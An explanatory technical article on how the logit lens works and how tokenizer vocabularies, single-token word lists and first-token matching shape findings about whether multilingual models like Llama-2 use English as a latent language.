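# How single-token words and tokenizers affect logit-lens measurements of a language model's latent language

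## How the logit lens reads a language, and how words become tokens

A language model predicts what text comes next in a series of steps called layers. The logit lens takes the model's internal state after one of the middle layers and converts it into a prediction, as though the remaining layers did not exist. Researchers can use it to check whether a multilingual model's intermediate states look like English when the prompt is in French and the answer is in Chinese.

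Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked Meta's Llama-2 models to translate French words into Chinese. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed the English word before the Chinese one. This may be due partly to the model and partly to the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works with. Separating the two requires knowing what the lens computes and where the units come from.

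### From hidden state to probabilities

Those units, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words, single characters, or single bytes of a character's encoding. A model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool for teaching these techniques. It gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens and other models split differently.

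For each token in the prompt the model looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to it. This running vector is the hidden state. If h⁽ʲ⁾ is the hidden state after layer j, then

h⁽ʲ⁾ = h⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + (what layer j adds),

where the addition depends on the hidden states at that position and at all earlier ones. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the largest 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. Within one model the length of the vector never changes.

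After the last layer the model has to turn this vector into a prediction, and for that it uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, each row as long as the hidden state. Write u_t for the row of token t, and h for the hidden state after a normalisation step that rescales it to a standard size. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product u_t · h: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A function called the softmax then exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1:

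P(token t) ∝ exp(u_t · h).

As a simplified example without normalisation, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a two-number hidden state h, which is (2, 1) at a middle layer and (1, 3) at the last one.

| Token | Row u_t | Middle layer: score | Middle layer: probability | Last layer: score | Last layer: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.12 |
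| 花 ("flower") | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.88 |
| the | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.04 | −2 | 0.002 |

The rows stay fixed, but as the hidden state changes, the favoured token changes from English to Chinese. The exponential also turns a small gap in score into a large gap in probability. A token that scores one point higher than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, whatever the other tokens score. Each token's probability still depends on all the scores, because the probabilities across the vocabulary sum to 1.

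### Applying the last step early

A model normally applies the unembedding step only to the final hidden state. But a hidden state from layer 15 has the same length as one from layer 32, so the same matrix can be applied to both. The formula stays the same, except that h now comes from a middle layer. Doing this at every layer gives a complete next-token distribution for each layer at every position in the prompt. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and named the method the logit lens.

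The logit lens may produce sensible output because each layer adds to a running sum, so a middle state is likely to sit in roughly the same coordinates as the final one. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its predictions would be unchanged, while the lens would produce gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the plain lens fails to produce plausible predictions for two real models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, explains that in general, training never prepares a middle state for the final unembedding matrix, so the resulting probabilities can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. That study therefore used only the last ten layers.

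### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this procedure from data compression. Byte-pair encoding starts with text split into single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and adds the new symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

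Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a text of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. The procedure soon forms "lo" and then "low", and separately forms "er" at the end of a word. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to "lower", which was not in the text, and produces two tokens, "low" and "er". In a real vocabulary, a frequent word gets its own entry and is called a single-token word, while a rare word stays in two or more pieces and is called a split word.

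The procedure chooses merges only by counting how often pairs occur, so most merges come from the language that makes up most of the text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) lists the first fifty merges of the tokenizer that Meta built for the original Llama model, and they include "the", "of" and "to". Each merge takes up one place in a vocabulary of limited size. A two-character Chinese word gets a place only if its characters appear together more often than the English fragments not yet added, which will rarely happen in a text with almost no Chinese.

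Some single characters also have no token of their own. The Llama tokenizer starts from a set of characters whose size depends on a setting called character coverage. According to Hayase and colleagues, the usual value is about 0.9995, meaning that the set accounts for 99.95% of the characters in the tokenizer's training text. Rarer characters are left out, and when one appears in a prompt, the tokenizer represents it with byte tokens. The UTF-8 standard encodes each character as a short sequence of bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so 256 byte tokens are enough to spell any character in any script. A model can also produce byte tokens in an order that forms no valid character, a side effect that *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) analyses.

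### The case of Llama-2

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, built with byte-pair encoding and byte fallback (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). *BigTranslate* (2023), a project to extend the original Llama to more than 100 languages, describes the same 32,000 entries as mainly English and Latin. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, found fewer than a thousand Chinese characters among them, far too few for ordinary Chinese text, and added 20,000 Chinese tokens. In the original vocabulary, the word 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") takes four tokens, one per character. The word 哲学 ("philosophy") also takes four, because 哲 has no entry and is encoded as three byte tokens, while 学 takes one.

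Writers on this subject usually attribute Llama-2's leaning towards English to its training text, which was 89.70% English and 0.13% Chinese. But Llama-2 uses the original Llama's tokenizer unchanged, and Meta appears to have built that tokenizer from a different mixture of text. Hayase and colleagues inferred the mixture from the order of the tokenizer's merges, since each merge shows which pair of tokens was the most frequent at that point.

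| | Text the model learned from, per Touvron and colleagues | Text behind the vocabulary, as Hayase and colleagues infer it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | about 49% |
| Code | part of an "unknown" 8.38% | about 19% |
| German | 0.17% | 5.1% |
| French | 0.16% | 5.3% |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 0.0% |

The right-hand column is an estimate, and its figures are shares of bytes, while the left-hand column rests on software that guessed the language of each document. Still, the gap is too big to be an artefact of that. European languages did much better in the vocabulary than in the model's own training, and Chinese did even worse. (The few hundred Chinese characters that have an entry presumably got in through the character-coverage setting and not by winning merges.)

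The tokenizer's training text determined which rows u_t exist, while the model's training text determined the numbers in those rows and how the layers transform h. A bias towards English could come from either text, and a logit-lens reading combines the two effects.

### Words the lens cannot report

The softmax spreads probability only over the entries in the vocabulary. "Flower" has a row in Llama-2's unembedding matrix, so the lens gives its probability at, say, layer 20. The word 哲学 has no row, so the lens gives no probability for it, however strongly a hidden state might point towards it. The closest substitute is the probability of its first byte, E5 in hexadecimal, which is also the first byte of 叉 ("fork") and many other characters.

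The invented three-token model shows how this can favour English. If we delete the row for 花, the probability of "flower" rises from 0.71 to 0.95, even though the middle-layer hidden state is unchanged. In a real model, a byte token would probably pick up some of the lost probability, and training with a different vocabulary would produce different hidden states. The example therefore shows only that the effect is possible, and its size in real models has to be measured.

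Researchers who compare languages with the logit lens have to decide how to handle words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. They can leave these words out, use the probability of the first token, or feed the model the tokens one at a time and multiply their probabilities, and each choice changes what the resulting number means.

### Token, language and computation

Studies of this kind can address three different questions: which token scores highest at a given layer, which language to attribute that token to, and which language, if any, the model's computation uses. It is easy to switch between these questions without noticing.

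Finding the highest-scoring token takes only arithmetic, so anyone with the model's weights and the same prompt can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

Tokens carry no language label, so the researcher has to decide which language to credit. Wendler and colleagues give the example of "an", a common token in English, French and German. To avoid this ambiguity, they wrote prompts with one obvious next word and tracked the probability of that word in each language they compared. Each of these is a language probability. The language probabilities at a layer need not add up to 1, because most of the vocabulary belongs to none of the tracked words. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese reasoning in language models, could not tell Japanese tokens from Chinese ones because the two languages share so many characters, so it reported only English against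 non-English.

Here, "latent language" means the language whose tokens get the most probability under the logit lens in the middle layers, whatever the language of the prompt and the answer. When English tokens get the most probability among those compared, the result is an "English readout". Both terms describe only the lens's output, so a model can have English as its latent language in this sense without necessarily computing in English.

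The question remains open partly because the lens's formula can miss part of a hidden state. Any part nearly at right angles to the token rows adds almost nothing to the scores, but later layers can still use it. Wendler and colleagues found that much of Llama-2's middle-layer state is of this kind, and concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is a weaker claim than that the model works in English. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a middle layer's top token, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top token. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* also treats its lens readings as suggestive, not causal, evidence.

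According to *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues (2026) obtained English tokens from middle states on a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the computation itself happens in English. But *Sparse Readout Prism* also tested lenses that, unlike the plain logit lens, are first fitted to a body of text. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English text gave "London" and one fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for the city, from the same hidden state.

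## Restricting the test to single-token words

Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts with one obvious next word so that they could attribute each answer to a single language. To make the languages easy to compare, they chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. Later studies have reused the prompts and sometimes the word list, so these choices also affect later work.

### Prompts with one right answer

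The experiments used three tasks. In the translation task, the model sees four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" with 雪 ("snow"), and then a fifth French word, "fleur". The prompt ends just after the opening quotation mark of the Chinese answer, so the next token should be 花. Other versions translate from German or Russian. The repetition task has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, and the model only has to copy the last word.

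In the cloze task, the model fills a blank in a sentence. GPT-4 wrote an English sentence beginning with each target word. The researchers then blanked out the word and translated the sentence with DeepL, a machine translation service. In the prompt for "flower", two solved examples come before the sentence to complete, which mentions gifts and gardens.

The experiments applied the logit lens at the prompt's final quotation mark, in every layer of the three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

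### Choosing the words

To build the list, they scanned Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that have their own entry and whose English translation has one too. They started from Chinese because it has many single-token words and puts no spaces between words, whereas an English word often has one entry with a leading space and another without. Still, Cui and Yao (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, counted only about 700 Chinese entries among the vocabulary's 32,000. The final list had 139 words, mostly nouns.

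For the other languages, they translated the list with DeepL, adding the cloze sentence so that DeepL would pick the right meaning of an ambiguous word. They dropped any translation that starts with the same token as the English word, because that token would count for both languages. French "photographier" shares "photo" with "photograph". They also dropped words that DeepL translated differently inside the cloze sentence. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. French probably lost the most words because it shares so much vocabulary with English, while Russian uses a different alphabet.

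The advantage of single tokens is that one next-token distribution contains both answers:

P(Chinese | h) = P(next token = 花 | h)

P(English | h) = P(next token = flower | h)

The ratio of the English word's probability to the Chinese word's is exp((u_flower − u_花) · h), so for a given h it depends only on the unembedding matrix's rows for "flower" and "花".

The logit lens can't directly compare the probabilities of two words if the tokenizer splits one of them. For example, if a tokenizer splits German "Blume" ("flower") into "Bl" and "ume", a researcher can measure the probability of "Bl", but "Bl" also begins "Blut" ("blood") and "Blatt" ("leaf"). The researcher can also supply "Bl" and run the model again to get the probability of "ume". Neither measurement is equivalent to the probability of the single token "flower".

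In practice, only the Chinese list met this standard. These are the counts for the repetition task:

| Language | Words | Single-token words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| English | 132 | 132 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |

The selection rule required English and Chinese words to be single tokens, but it did not require this of French, German or Russian words. A Russian comparison therefore usually compares a whole English word with the first token of a Russian one. A fairer test would also select words in the other direction, starting from single-token Russian words and translating them into English, however many tokens the translations take. That list would be short because Llama-2's vocabulary contains so few whole Russian words.

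### English first, then Chinese

On the Chinese translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes show the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one gets noticeable probability. The distribution there is nearly flat. Its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a perfectly even spread over 32,000 tokens. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rises steeply and then declines. The Chinese word's probability rises slowly, overtakes the English word's, and then increases sharply in the last five layers.

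In the largest model, the entropy in layers 41 to 70 is one or two bits, equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens. The lens output in those layers is therefore concentrated on a few tokens, and the most likely word is English. This happens even when a translation prompt is written only in French and Chinese. On the translation prompts, the probability of the source-language word stays at zero throughout.

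The translation result pools 353 prompts: 120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian. They draw on the same 139 Chinese words, so most words appear two or three times. The published error bars treat the prompts as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow. This hardly matters, because the pattern recurs in three models and two tasks.

Wendler and colleagues found the same order with French, German and Russian as the target language, and with Chinese in Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. The only exception was the Chinese repetition task, where Chinese rose alongside English.

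The prompts themselves do not force an English readout. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, ran similar tasks on three models, with 16,146 translation prompts into nine languages, none of them English. English remained a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B but was weaker in the more multilingual models, Aya-23-8B and especially Apertus-8B. The three models also have different tokenizers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of the vocabulary.

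### The "concept space" interpretation

It would be natural to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English first and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues rejected this reading, because most of the middle-layer hidden state has little to do with any token. They measured this with a quantity they call token energy:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(u_t, h) over all tokens t) ÷ (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s and t)

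The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The numerator measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the token rows in general, and the denominator how closely those rows line up with one another. A hidden state that resembled a typical token row would score about 1. In the 70-billion-parameter model, E stays near 0.2 until about layer 70, then rises to 0.3 as the lens output switches from English to Chinese.

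From this they proposed three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the model works out what the input means, and the hidden state is almost unrelated to the next token. In layers 41 to 70, the state represents a concept, along with other information such as which language the answer should be in. In layers 71 to 80, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that is no longer useful. The middle phase takes place in a "concept space" that lies closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones, which they attribute to the large amount of English in the training data.

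They illustrate the idea with a sketch in which one axis stands for language and another for sweetness. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the first coordinate be language, with English negative and Chinese positive, and let the second be the concept "sweet". Give the two tokens these rows, both of length 1:

- sweet: (−0.6, 0.8)
- 甜 ("sweet"): (0.8, 0.6)

The hidden state (0, 10) has a concept component but no language component. The English token scores 8 and the Chinese token 6, so "sweet" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 甜. The lens gives a clear English readout even though the state is neutral between the two languages, only because the English token's row points more directly along the concept axis.

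Wendler and colleagues conclude that English may still be a pivot, but through its meanings rather than as a sequence of English words. The measurements are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Low token energy shows that the logit lens misses much of the hidden state, but not what that part contains. Wendler and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the concept space is structured.

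### What one token each does not equalise

English still leads in the middle layers when the English and Chinese words are each a single token, so splitting Chinese words into several tokens cannot be the only cause of its lead. But two single-token words can still differ in ways that affect their scores.

The biggest difference is how much training each token received. Llama-2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese, so a word equally common in both languages would have occurred hundreds of times more often in English. The gap between the tokens is likely still very large, but it is smaller than that because 花 also occurs inside longer words such as 花园 ("garden"), and every occurrence trains the same row.

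This matters because each training step changes the rows of the unembedding matrix. With the standard training objective and the simplest update rule, the change to a row is proportional to

(1 − P(t)) h if t is the correct next token,

−P(t) h if it is not.

Here h is the final-layer hidden state. Each time a token occurs in training, its row moves towards the hidden state that preceded it, and each wrong prediction of the token moves the row away. The row for "flower" has moved towards hidden states far more often than the row for 花, and in a wider range of contexts. It might therefore align better with a general concept of flowers, as the English row does in the example above. If so, part of the English lead comes from the rows, and the hidden state itself need not favour English. The single-token comparison cannot be used to separate these two explanations, because each score is the product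 of a row and the hidden state.

A row's length also affects its token's score. Llama-2-70B's rows have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and its hidden states have a length of about 90. Suppose two rows have the same cosine of 0.1 with the hidden state, but one is a standard deviation longer. The longer row's score is higher by 0.23 × 90 × 0.1 ≈ 2.1, which makes its token about eight times as probable. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't show whether English rows are longer than Chinese ones. A researcher could check this from the model's weights.

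English words also have more tokens that can count as a match than Chinese words do. "Flower" has entries with and without a leading space, and Wendler and colleagues also counted shorter beginnings such as "fl". These extra matches can raise the measured probability of English, while omitting synonyms can lower it. If the lens puts some probability on "blossom", a list that contains only "flower" understates English. Chinese is understated too if the model favours a Chinese word that isn't on the list.

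The test can also overstate the probability of Chinese words. The logit lens gives probabilities only for the next token, so it cannot distinguish 花 ("flower") as a complete word from 花 as the start of 花园 ("garden"). Any probability of 花园 therefore counts toward 花. The effect is probably small in these prompts, since all the worked examples have one-character answers.

### Which words pass the filter

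A single-token Chinese word in Llama-2 is nearly always a single character. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) gives an example in which the tokenizer splits even the common word 科学 ("science").

Most Chinese words have more than one character. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *LexCHI*, analysed 99,121 distinct words from film and television subtitles and found that 5.4% have one character, 46.2% have two and 24.7% have three. However, *Rank-frequency relation for Chinese characters* (2013) reports that one-character words make up about 10% of distinct words but 54% of the words in running modern text. Many of these are presumably grammatical words such as 的 and 是, which a list of mostly nouns leaves out. The 139 words are therefore not representative of either Chinese vocabulary or ordinary Chinese text.

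Some of the single-token Chinese answers are hardly words, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a Chinese character does not always correspond to a word. For example, the translation prompt pairs "siège" ("seat") with 座 and "vertu" ("virtue") with 德, but the usual modern words are 座位 and 美德. On such items, the model has to learn from the examples that a single character will do. If it favours the ordinary two-character word instead, the lens would still count the probability as Chinese for 座, which comes first in 座位, but would miss it for 德, which comes second in 美德.

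The choice of nouns may also make English look stronger than it is in ordinary text. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word the model wrote, GPT-4o judged whether an English translation or close synonym appeared among the tokens decoded from the model's layers. Nouns and verbs often had such a match, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, prepositions and determiners (words like "the" and "some") seldom did. Across all words in the Mandarin sentences, the share with an English match ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. This measure is looser than a language probability because it records only whether an English word appeared, not whether it was more probable than the Chinese one. Still, the results suggest that a list of nouns over-represents the words most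 likely to show an English stage.

Requiring a one-token English translation for each Chinese word also favours concepts that both languages express with one short, common word. Kinship terms often fail this requirement. For "brother", Schut and colleagues list 哥哥 (older brother), 弟弟 (younger brother) and 兄弟 (brothers). Such cases would be especially useful for testing the concept-space account. If the middle layers represent an older brother as one concept, as Chinese does, a purely English-leaning space would be a poor description. But the restricted word list contains only words with a neat English equivalent, so it provides little evidence about concepts that English divides up differently.

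### Using the rule with other models and languages

A list that works for one tokenizer may fail for another. Schut and colleagues deliberately chose words that vary in length, and counted the tokens each word takes in four models. These are the shares that take a single token:

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 78% | 61% | 52% |
| Aya-23-35B | 79% | 73% | 50% | 31% |
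| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 55% | 31% | 27% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 87% | 0% | 33% | 23% |

English has the most single-token words in every model, even Aya-23-35B, which was trained for 23 languages. Mixtral's zero for Chinese is surprising because Cui and Yao found 1,459 Chinese entries in the vocabulary of the smaller Mixtral-8x7B. The tokenizer probably puts a separate space marker before Chinese text, as the original LLaMA tokenizer does, and the count probably includes that marker. Every one-character word would then take at least two tokens. Whether a word counts as a single token can therefore depend on how a researcher calls the tokenizer.

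Reusing the list also makes agreement between studies weaker evidence than it seems. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same scan of Llama-2's vocabulary and the same number of Chinese words, 139. Their counts for German, French and Russian (120, 118 and 115) match the numbers of translation prompts into Chinese in the original experiment, so they probably used the same data. They also kept only the words the model translated correctly, which removes the harder cases.

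They then took what part of each layer adds to the hidden state and compared it with the token rows for "book" in several languages. On translations from German or Russian into Chinese, English was closest in layers 16 to 26 of Llama-2-7B. English was also closest in layers 15 to 24 in further tests on Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which included translations from French and Japanese. This supports the original finding with a different measurement and in more than one model. But the measurement still relies on the token rows, and the Llama-2-7B result comes from a single word, so it provides little evidence about words outside the list.

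Applying the rule strictly to every language would make the comparisons fairer but the samples very small. Llama-2 would be left with 15 Russian words, and all else being equal, an average over 15 words has a margin of error about three times as wide as one over 139. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran into this problem when searching for internal features tied to emotions. A single-token scan had about 18 English words per emotion, but only about six in French or Spanish. The search found no emotion features specific to a language other than English, but the paper gives that result little weight because the scan missed every emotion word longer than one token.

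## Counting a word by its first token

The formulas for single-token words count only "flower" and 花, but in an appendix Wendler and colleagues give a broader rule that adds up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. They needed this rule because most of their German and Russian words have no token of their own. It also covers English and Chinese, so even the single-token test uses first-token matching.

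### The rule

If w is the correct word in a language, the rule is

P(language) = sum of P(next token = t) over all t in Start(w),

where Start(w) is the set of tokens that w could begin with. To find them, the researchers took every prefix of the word, with and without a leading space, and kept the ones that have an entry in Llama-2's vocabulary. For Chinese and Russian they also allowed for spelling the word in byte tokens. In UTF-8 the character 花 is E8 8A B1, so its first byte token is E8. For this word the appendix counts the following tokens, with an underscore standing for a leading space:

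| Word | Tokens counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| flower | f, fl, flow, _f, _fl, _flo, _flow, _flower | 8 |
| 花 | 花, byte E8 | 2 |

Counting some of the shorter pieces makes sense because a count limited to "_flower" would miss the word when no space precedes it. The list includes the whole word only with a leading space, but the prompt ends at an opening quotation mark, where ordinary text continues without a space. If the list is complete, the tokenizer has to split "flower" there, starting with "f", "fl" or "flow".

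Counting the other pieces is harder to justify. A byte-pair tokenizer normally splits the same string the same way every time. In Llama-2's training text, "flower" after a space was therefore always "_flower", and "flower" without a space always began with the same one of the three short pieces, so at most two of the eight tokens ever began the word. The byte token E8 never began 花 in that text, because 花 has its own vocabulary entry. If the trained model gives E8 some probability in its final output, that probability is almost certainly for a different character.

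### Why the sum is an upper bound

A model can write a word only by producing one of its starting tokens and then the rest of it. The probability of the word is therefore

P(w) = sum of P(t) × P(rest of w | t) over all t in Start(w).

The second factor is never more than 1, so P(w) can't exceed the plain sum of P(t) that the rule uses. The gap is widest for short, common tokens. The token "f" also begins "fire", "from" and many other words, so only a small part of its probability comes from "flower".

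Some invented numbers show how this can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose the lens gives these probabilities at two layers of an imaginary model:

| Token | Counted as | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| _flower | English | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| _fl | English | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| f | English | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 花 | Chinese | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| byte E8 | Chinese | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| all others | neither | 0.32 | 0.45 |

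Suppose also that "_fl" and "f" always continue into other words, such as "flute" and "fire", and that E8 always continues into another character, such as 莲 ("lotus"). At layer A, 花 is more probable than "flower" (0.26 against 0.22), but first-token matching gives English the higher total (0.40 against 0.28) because it counts the short English prefixes. At layer B, "flower" is more probable than 花 (0.22 against 0.15), but first-token matching gives Chinese the higher total (0.31 against 0.24) because it counts the shared byte E8.

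Upper bounds on the probabilities of two words don't show which word is more probable. A researcher can make a safer comparison with the same data by comparing the probability of the whole-word English token alone with the total probability of all the starting tokens of the word in the other language. If English still leads, short prefixes can't explain its lead. The published curves show only the sums, so readers can't make this comparison from them.

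Some evidence suggests that the prefixes do little harm in the best-known case. When Llama-2-7B translates "fleur" into Chinese, the most likely token in the intermediate layers is the whole word "flower". In the largest model, the lens output in those layers is also concentrated on a few tokens. If the whole word is among them, little probability is left for unrelated words beginning with "f". This evidence does not cover English words that the tokenizer splits.

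The bound also helps interpret results for languages with few single-token words. Wendler and colleagues tested Estonian, though only one of their 99 Estonian words is a single token. In the translation task, the middle layers still favoured English, and Estonian overtook it only at the end. First-token matching can overstate the Estonian word's probability but can't understate it, so counting only first tokens doesn't explain the low Estonian probability in the middle layers. The bound doesn't rule out that the list contained the wrong Estonian word or that the tokenizer affected what the model learned.

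### Tokens that two languages share

The original study discarded pairs such as "photograph" and "photographier", which share a starting token, and the word counts suggest that this filter was strict. The study dropped 24 of the 139 words for Russian, which shares no letters with English, so it must have dropped those for other reasons, such as mismatched translations. It dropped 83 for French, about 60 more, probably because they shared tokens with English. A single letter is also a token, so a strict filter would drop any French word that starts with the same letter as its English translation.

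German kept 104 words, which is surprising for a language with so many close relatives of English words. This is probably because German capitalises its nouns. German "Hand" and English "hand" mean the same thing, but one starts with "H" and the other with "h", so they share no starting token and the pair passes the filter. However, "Hand" is also ordinary English at the start of a sentence or in a title. The filter removes only tokens that appear on both lists, so it can miss tokens that belong to both languages.

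Another option is to avoid the languages where the problem is worst. *Getting More from Less* (2024), a study of how training on a few languages improves a model in others, reports that prefixes shared with English introduce errors, and so applies the lens only to Chinese, Japanese and Russian. This avoids overlap with English letters, but Chinese and Japanese share characters with each other, and many characters share each first byte. Every Russian letter begins with one of two bytes, D0 or D1, so a rule that counts byte tokens would hardly distinguish one Russian word from another if those tokens received much probability.

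Discarding words also changes the sample, because the discarded words are mostly ones that look alike in the two languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which studies how translation develops during a model's training, keeps such words and groups them by whether the source and target words share no tokens, some tokens or all of them. Grouping English and target-language words the same way would show how much a measurement depends on shared tokens. Some groups in the paper's data are empty, however, such as French and Japanese words with identical tokens.

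### The case of "_prepar"

A filter can check only the languages on its list. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2 to translate French "préparation" into Chinese (expected answer 准备). The top token in the intermediate layers was "_prepar", which they call an English token and use to illustrate the model's internal preference for English.

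"_prepar" begins the English words "prepare" and "preparation", as well as Spanish "preparar" and Italian "preparare". The French word has an accent on its first "e", so the model wasn't simply copying the start of the source word. The token could still belong to any of the other three languages, none of which appears in the prompt. English is the most plausible candidate because it dominated the model's training text, but this reasoning assumes part of what the lens is supposed to show. "_prepar" could also be a good match for the general idea of preparing, independent of any particular language.

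In a study that compares only English and Chinese, "_prepar" would count as English, and the ambiguity would not be visible in the results. If the study included Spanish, the filter would drop English "preparation" and Spanish "preparación" because they share the token. Adding a language can therefore remove words from the English list that seemed unproblematic before. Zhong and colleagues use "_prepar" only as an illustration, and their measurements multiply the probabilities of all of a word's tokens.

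Requiring the whole word doesn't remove every overlap, though. Lucie-7B, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of English and French, sometimes gave English answers a higher probability than French ones on French fill-in-the-blank sentences. The other models trained from scratch on a balanced mixture relied mainly on their own language. Zhong and colleagues made sure that the two answers in each pair differed, but they point out that some of the English answers are also French words with a similar meaning. English "route" and French "chemin" would be such a pair, because "route" is also an everyday French word for a road. If the model favours "route" as a French word, the test still counts it as English.

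### Words missing from the list

A missing synonym, such as "blossom" for "flower", makes the test count too little, unlike the errors so far, which make it count too much. The upper bound doesn't correct this because it applies only to the listed word. In the original experiment, missing synonyms may lower the counts for German, French and Russian more often than for English. The English words had to be single tokens, which favours the most common word for a concept, but the words in those three languages didn't have to be.

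Estonian is again an extreme case. On the fill-in-the-blank task, Llama-2-7B never predicted the expected Estonian word at its last layer, although that word had slightly more than zero probability in the intermediate layers. The task accepts only one answer, so an unlisted synonym scores zero, just as a wrong word does. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the task may be too hard for a model trained on so little Estonian text. They also suggest that including synonyms, or having people write the sentences instead of GPT-4, might raise the score.

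Leaving out other forms of the same word causes a similar loss. The tokens counted for "flower" include neither "Flower" nor "flowers". If a middle layer represents the concept without specifying capitalization or number, some of the English probability will fall on tokens that are not counted. Chinese nouns have no capitals and usually no plural ending, so this omission lowers the measured probability for English but not for Chinese.

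### Larger word sets without shared tokens

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, changed the method to deal with both missing synonyms and shared tokens. They start from a concept, such as CAT, and collect all the words that express it in each language from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by meaning. For German this gives "Katze" and "Kater" (a tomcat). For SHOP in French it gives "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". They then replace each word with its starting tokens and add up the probabilities:

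P(concept C in language ℓ) = sum of P(t) over the starting tokens of all words for C in ℓ.

They also require that no token appear in more than one of the sets they compare. Their first experiment, which copies a hidden state from one translation prompt into another, tracks two concepts in Italian, Chinese and English. That makes six sets, and they reject the combination if any two share a token. The rule therefore also applies to different concepts in the same language. For example, the first token of French "nuage" ("cloud") is "nu", which also begins "nuit" ("night"), so CLOUD and NIGHT can't be paired if "nu" is in both sets.

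These requirements conflict, because every synonym adds starting tokens and each added token could clash with another. Clashes seem to have greatly reduced the variety of concepts in the sample. The concepts come from a list of 200 picturable words, and the researchers drew 200 random pairs of prompts. If all the words had been usable, the source prompts would be expected to cover about 126 different concepts, but they covered only 41. Other limits on the data may also have contributed.

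With these sets, a token can also be counted towards the wrong language. In the SHOP example, the French words "commerce" and "boutique" are also English words. If the English set contains only "shop" and "store", the sets share no whole word, but a middle layer that assigns probability to English "commerce" would still raise the French score. Adding these synonyms makes the measurement more ambiguous than using "magasin" alone.

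The difficulty grows with the number of languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset to compare 13 languages, which makes 78 pairs for each concept. They describe the dataset as minimising token overlap, so some overlap may remain. On English-to-Chinese prompts, the multilingual model Aya-23-8B gave some probability to Japanese in layers 20 to 27, and they suggest that the model draws on related languages. But their sample prompt includes the Chinese word 心脏 ("heart"), and the Japanese word 心臓 starts with the same character. If pairs like this remained in the data, some of the Japanese probability could be Chinese probability counted a second time. The result may still be right, since Aya-23 was trained on Japanese, but a comparison limited to words with different first characters would be more convincing.

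Trinley and colleagues also applied a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. The threshold removes small, scattered probabilities, but a shared token can easily exceed it. The threshold can also remove real matches. If a language has three synonyms with a probability of 0.08 each, the language scores 0.24 when the threshold applies to their sum, but zero when it applies to each token.

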